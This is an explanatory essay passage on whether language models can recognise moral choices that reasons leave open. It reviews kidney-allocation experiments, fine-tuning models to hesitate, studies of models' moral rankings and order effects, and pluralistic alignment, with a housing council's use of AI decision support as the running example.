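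In the main experiment, each model went through 14 pairs of patients 60 times. The patients differed in age, drinking and number of dependents. People had chosen against the majority in 17% of their answers, whereas the models made the less common choice in between 0.2% and 6% of theirs. This comparison is limited because it compares many people with one model answering many times. One decisive person who answered 60 times might vary as little. Dickerson and colleagues reply that a hospital would use a single model repeatedly, so patients would face that model's spread of answers.

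The test of indecision avoids that difficulty, because each person could decline to choose. The researchers added the option to flip a coin, which people had taken in about 30% of answers in the original experiment. The models hardly ever took it. Claude 3.5 Haiku took it most often, but still much less often than people did.

In place of the coin, the researchers offered "Both patients deserve the kidney", "Neither patient deserves the kidney", "Both patients are too similar" and "I need more information". The models still rarely declined to choose, although the wording affected how often Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash did. None of these phrases describes an underdetermined choice, in which choosing either patient would be reasonable. The third is closest to equality and the fourth to a missing fact.

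A coin flip is also an imperfect sign that a choice is underdetermined, because people in the earlier kidney surveys seem to have declined to choose for several reasons. Someone who sees that reasons permit either choice may also still pick a patient. These models were far more decisive than people, but the result doesn't show how many of the models' verdicts were false.

Other results make it more likely that some were. In a separate experiment with eight patient profiles, several models chose almost entirely on one attribute. Both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, and Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the lighter drinker. People also tended to favour younger patients, but other differences could outweigh age. A model that gives one value absolute priority can treat a choice as open only when the patients are equal on that value. Few people would defend giving drinking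 habits absolute priority.

When the researchers removed the memory of earlier questions, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro were given a young heavy drinker and an old light drinker in the same health, and both chose whichever patient appeared as "Patient A". In effect, the order of the list decided between the two values, and the output did not reveal this. In the 14-pair experiment, swapping the patients' positions changed Claude 3.5 Haiku's preferred patient in 36% of pairs and Gemini 2.5 Pro's in none. The changes occurred only in pairs where the patients had different numbers of dependents.

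### Teaching a model to hesitate

Dickerson and colleagues then tried to correct the models' decisiveness by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small set of examples. They used four open models, with 4 to 27 billion parameters, and the human answers from McElfresh and colleagues' second study of indecision. They trained the models on each person's first 30 answers, 3,960 in all, and tested them on the last ten.

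On the version with a coin, the best model, Qwen 3 14B, predicted 45% of people's answers before the training and 66% afterwards. None of the four models chose the coin before the training, and all of them chose it in a substantial share of cases afterwards. But over 60% of their indecisive answers came in cases where the person had decided, and they missed over 75% of the cases where the person had been indecisive. These error rates are almost the same as in the invented housing test.

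This is a weak result. If people flip the coin in 30% of cases and a model flips it equally often but at random, 70% of the model's flips will fall on cases the person decided, and the model will miss 70% of the person's flips. If people hesitated in about 30% of cases here, the fine-tuned models may have learned little more than how often to hesitate.

Some of the misplacement was unavoidable because the prompt described the two patients but not the person whose answer the model had to predict. If one person flips a coin over a pair and another chooses a patient, no model given only the pair can match both. Two much simpler methods, a decision tree and a small neural network, reached 64% and 67%, so the limit probably lies partly in the data. A better training set would contain cases that a panel has agreed are open, with the panel's reasons, instead of one-off answers from people who may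 have hesitated for different reasons.

### Models from 2026

Stronger models might do better. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick between January and April 2026. They examined whether a model's choices fit any ranking of moral values, or any mixture of rankings, but did not test for indecision.

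Each question described two wrongs that violated different moral principles and asked which was worse. There were seven principles (physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity), which make 21 pairs. The researchers wrote out the pairs at six levels of severity and in two orders, which gave 12 sets of questions for each model and 60 sets altogether. They read the probabilities that the model gave to "1" and "2" as its first output, and applied three tests to each set.

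- **One ranking, loosely followed.** Some ranking of the seven principles exists such that, in every pair, the higher one gets a probability of at least 50%. This held in 36 of the 60 sets.
- **One ranking, firmly followed.** The same, with a probability of at least 90%. This held in 8 sets.
- **A mixture of rankings.** The probabilities could have come from drawing one ranking at random for each question. This held in 13 sets.

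The third test rules out some patterns that the first allows. Suppose a model always rates *x* as worse than *y*, and *y* as worse than *z*. Then every ranking it might be drawing from places *x* above *z*, so it cannot rate *x* as worse than *z* only half the time. In general, a mixture requires that

P(*x* over *y*) + P(*y* over *z*) − P(*x* over *z*) ≤ 1

for any three principles. With seven principles it also has to meet further conditions.

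The mixture test is the important one for underdetermined choices. If several rankings are permissible, a system might reasonably use different ones on different occasions, and it could then fail the loose test without making a mistake. For example, a program might answer each question by drawing at random from the three orderings of four options that produced a circle of two-thirds majorities. It would fail the loose test, because no single ranking fits the circle, but pass the mixture test. So failing the loose test, as 24 sets did, does not by itself show a fault. But 47 of the 60 sets failed the mixture test, and no collection of complete rankings, permissible or not, can explain their answers.

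GPT-5.2 did best, passing the three tests in 10, 6 and 5 of its 12 sets. Gemini and Llama never passed the mixture test.

The order in which the two wrongs were presented affected the newer models too. In 26 of 30 comparisons, reversing it changed the resulting ranking or the places where no ranking fitted. In one of Grok's sets, violations of physical care moved from worst of the seven to second least bad. No permissible weighting depends on which wrong comes first, so these changes are errors even if each ranking would be defensible on its own.

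None of this showed when Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's probabilities across severity levels and orders. Four of the five models then passed both the loose test and the mixture test, and all four ranked physical care first and loyalty last, as most people do. A tester who saw only the averages would conclude that the models share a sensible, stable set of priorities. For the council's test, this means comparing the answers in the two orders before averaging them, and reporting how often they differ.

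The experiment has several limits. The researchers switched off the models' ability to reason before answering, and models that reason first may reach different conclusions. They left out Anthropic's Claude because its probabilities are not available. Developers have since released stronger models. Violations of physical care were also more severe than violations of loyalty at every severity level, which could explain part of the rankings but not why they changed with the order.

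The prompt also required a number, so a model could not decline to choose without breaking the instruction. Gemini sometimes gave some probability to words such as "Both" or "Neither", but never more than 0.074%. A model that followed the instruction perfectly would also avoid those words, so these low probabilities do not show that Gemini would have been decisive if the prompt had allowed other answers.

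### Right answers for the right reasons

A model that passes the council's test might only have learned how hard choices are usually described, from the many discussions of them in its training data. Sartre's student, for example, often appears in philosophy courses, and a model can learn to call his choice difficult without being sensitive to what makes it difficult.

Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues, writing in *Nature* in February 2026, distinguish moral performance, which is producing morally acceptable outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them because of the morally relevant considerations. According to *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026), which builds on their work, tests of performance are open to a "facsimile problem", in which a model imitates the surface of moral reasoning without having stable commitments. Haas and colleagues add that testing is difficult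 because moral decisions depend on many considerations that change with the context, and because developers deploy the same models in societies with different values. They recommend both adversarial and confirmatory tests.

They care about competence for a practical reason. The University of Alabama at Birmingham, a co-author's university, quotes the paper as saying that proof of competence "is likely to be the best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale". A test can cover only a small share of the cases a system will handle, and the council has better grounds for trusting the system on the rest if it responds to the right features.

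To test whether a model can recognize choices that reasons do not settle, a tester could change a famous dilemma to remove the conflict. Sartre's student must choose between staying with his mother and leaving to join the Free French. The tester could add that his mother has already moved safely to London and wants him to join her there. He can now fight and live near her, so leaving is plainly better. If the model still classifies the choice as having no right answer, it has matched the familiar story and ignored the reasons. The tester should also include choices that reasons do not settle but that do not resemble famous dilemmas, such as one between two ordinary applications for a parking space.

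Other researchers test the steps that lead to a verdict. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, score models on five skills: identifying the morally relevant features of a case, weighting them, giving moral reasons for those features, combining them into a judgement, and recognising when information is missing. A system needs the last skill to tell a case where it should ask for a medical report from one where no applicant has the strongest claim. The researchers criticise existing tests for using stories that point out the relevant features in advance. When they mixed those features with irrelevant detail, several models did worse than people.

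*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) reports more encouraging results. It made morally irrelevant changes to cases and asked eight models to list the features that mattered. The changes affected how many features the models listed, but had less effect on the moral content of the lists. If that result holds up, models may be more dependable at finding considerations than at weighing them. A council could then use a model to point out what an officer has overlooked in a file, and leave the weighing to the committee.

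### Three kinds of pluralism

A tester also has to decide what counts as an ideal answer when several are reasonable. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers on the moral competence of language models and found that most compared the models with a supposed ground truth, even though reasonable people disagree about many of the cases. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) offers three alternatives.

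An "Overton" pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers, so if asked about A and B, it would explain the case for each applicant. (The name comes from the Overton window, the range of policies a public finds acceptable at a given time.) A "steerable" model answers from whichever perspective the user selects, so it would apply the priority the council specified. A "distributional" model gives each answer as often as a particular population does, so it would name A 60% of the time if 60% of residents would choose A.

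Distributional pluralism is useful for predicting a survey but poorly suited to decision support. Each officer sees one answer, not the distribution, so an officer who reads "A" does not know that the next might read "B". The council would in effect be running an undisclosed lottery with odds set by public opinion. The kidney study mostly tests models for distributional pluralism, since it compares their answers with the spread of human answers. A model that always replied "either patient would be a reasonable choice" in open cases would score poorly on that comparison but do well by the council's standard.

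Presenting a range is much closer to what the officer needs, provided somebody has decided where the range ends. A model that describes every view held by a sizeable group may include indefensible ones and leave out a defensible view that few people hold. Yaacov proposes a fixed moral threshold that excludes indefensible positions and leaves several acceptable ones. Local institutions can add their own priorities within that range. The council's limits of 0.4 and 0.6 serve a similar purpose for one decision.

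The council would use steerability to get those limits into the model. For decision support, the best model is therefore one that accepts the committee's range and reports everything the range permits. Steering alone would not be enough, since a model told to put need first will name A and never mention B. Testers can check both abilities by narrowing the range to 0.52 to 0.6, which should make A the winner, and then widening it again. Few of the papers in Snoswell and colleagues' survey test steerability.

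### What developers ask of their models

Developers publish guidelines for how their models should handle contested moral questions. In its February 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI generally asks the assistant to describe the relevant laws, norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance. But the assistant should say that clear violations of human rights, such as slavery, are wrong. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks for balanced information where reasonable, informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous, and warns against false balance.

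Both documents come closest to the first of Sorensen and colleagues' three kinds. They are also of limited use to a council because they respond to disagreement between people. Nobody outside the housing office has an opinion about A and B, so a model that looks for a public controversy will not find one and may name an applicant. People can also disagree for decades about a question that the reasons do settle. A guideline aimed at underdetermined choices would have the model check whether the result changes under different reasonable weightings, and report when it does.

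A guideline describes what a developer intends, so the council has to test what the model does. It should repeat the test whenever the provider updates the model, because an update could change the error rates even if the published guidelines stay the same.

### What behaviour can show

Wang thinks that no test of this kind can show that a language model has identified an underdetermined choice. In his view, a model asked about Lisbon and Barcelona only plays the part of someone choosing a holiday, by predicting what text comes next. It has no objective of its own, such as saving money or enjoying the architecture. He argues that even if we treat the model as a decision-maker, its choices alone cannot distinguish underdetermination from equality or uncertainty, because that takes conceptual and moral reflection.

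His objection holds for the experiments described here, because a coin flip can mean several things and a forced choice between two wrongs does not allow the answer "neither is worse". It is weaker against a series of linked cases.

Suppose a model reports no winner between A and B. If it is treating them as equal, a small improvement to A should make it choose A. If it lacks a fact, supplying the fact should produce a verdict. If it is reading the files carelessly, it should sometimes fail to rank the improved A above the original. If the model instead still reports no winner after either change, always ranks the improved A above the original, and chooses A when the improvement is large, its behavior fits underdetermination rather than any of these three explanations.

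The remaining rival explanation is that the model might be treating a single weight as correct and reporting that it does not know which. It would still ignore small improvements, respond to large ones and always rank the improved A above the original. The tester could ask the model which explanation is true, but its answer would be the kind of text that Wang distrusts. The same problem arises with people. Some philosophers think that one of the student's options is better and he can't tell which, but they have the same evidence of his behaviour as everyone else.

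A tester can also reply that the council does not need proof of recognition in Wang's sense, because the tracking condition requires only that the output respond to the relevant reasons, which altered cases test. Wang concedes that a model could in theory learn to predict which choices people find hard, but he considers this normatively very different from deliberating about them. That difference may matter a great deal if the software decides alone, but if it advises an officer, the officer can deliberate, as long as the software flags hard choices reliably.

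The council can also avoid relying on the language model for the verdict. The model would read the files and propose scores for need and benefit, and a separate program would apply every permissible weight. Anyone could then see why the program reported no winner, whether or not the model can identify open cases. The council would still need to test the scores. If the model rated A's need at 0.90 when A's file came first and at 0.70 when it came second, the order of the files would determine whether A and B were an open case or B won at every permissible weight.
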